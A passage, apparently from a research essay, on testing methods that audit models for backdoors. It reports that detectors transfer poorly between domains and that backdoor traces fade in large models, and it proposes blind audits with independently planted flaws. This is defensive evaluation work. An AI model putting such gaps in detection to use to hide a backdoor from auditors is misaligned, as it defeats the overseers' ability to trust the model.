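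Finally, the method has to work on flaws it was not designed to detect. Reese and colleagues report that detectors designed for one domain, such as images, often failed in another, such as text. Analysing weights worked best on small models with reference sets, and on large models the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Pitzalis and colleagues held out one type of trigger in their work with adapters, which is a good start. A stronger test would have a separate team plant the flaws, include models with no planted flaws, and keep the answers secret until the auditors had committed to their method and threshold.
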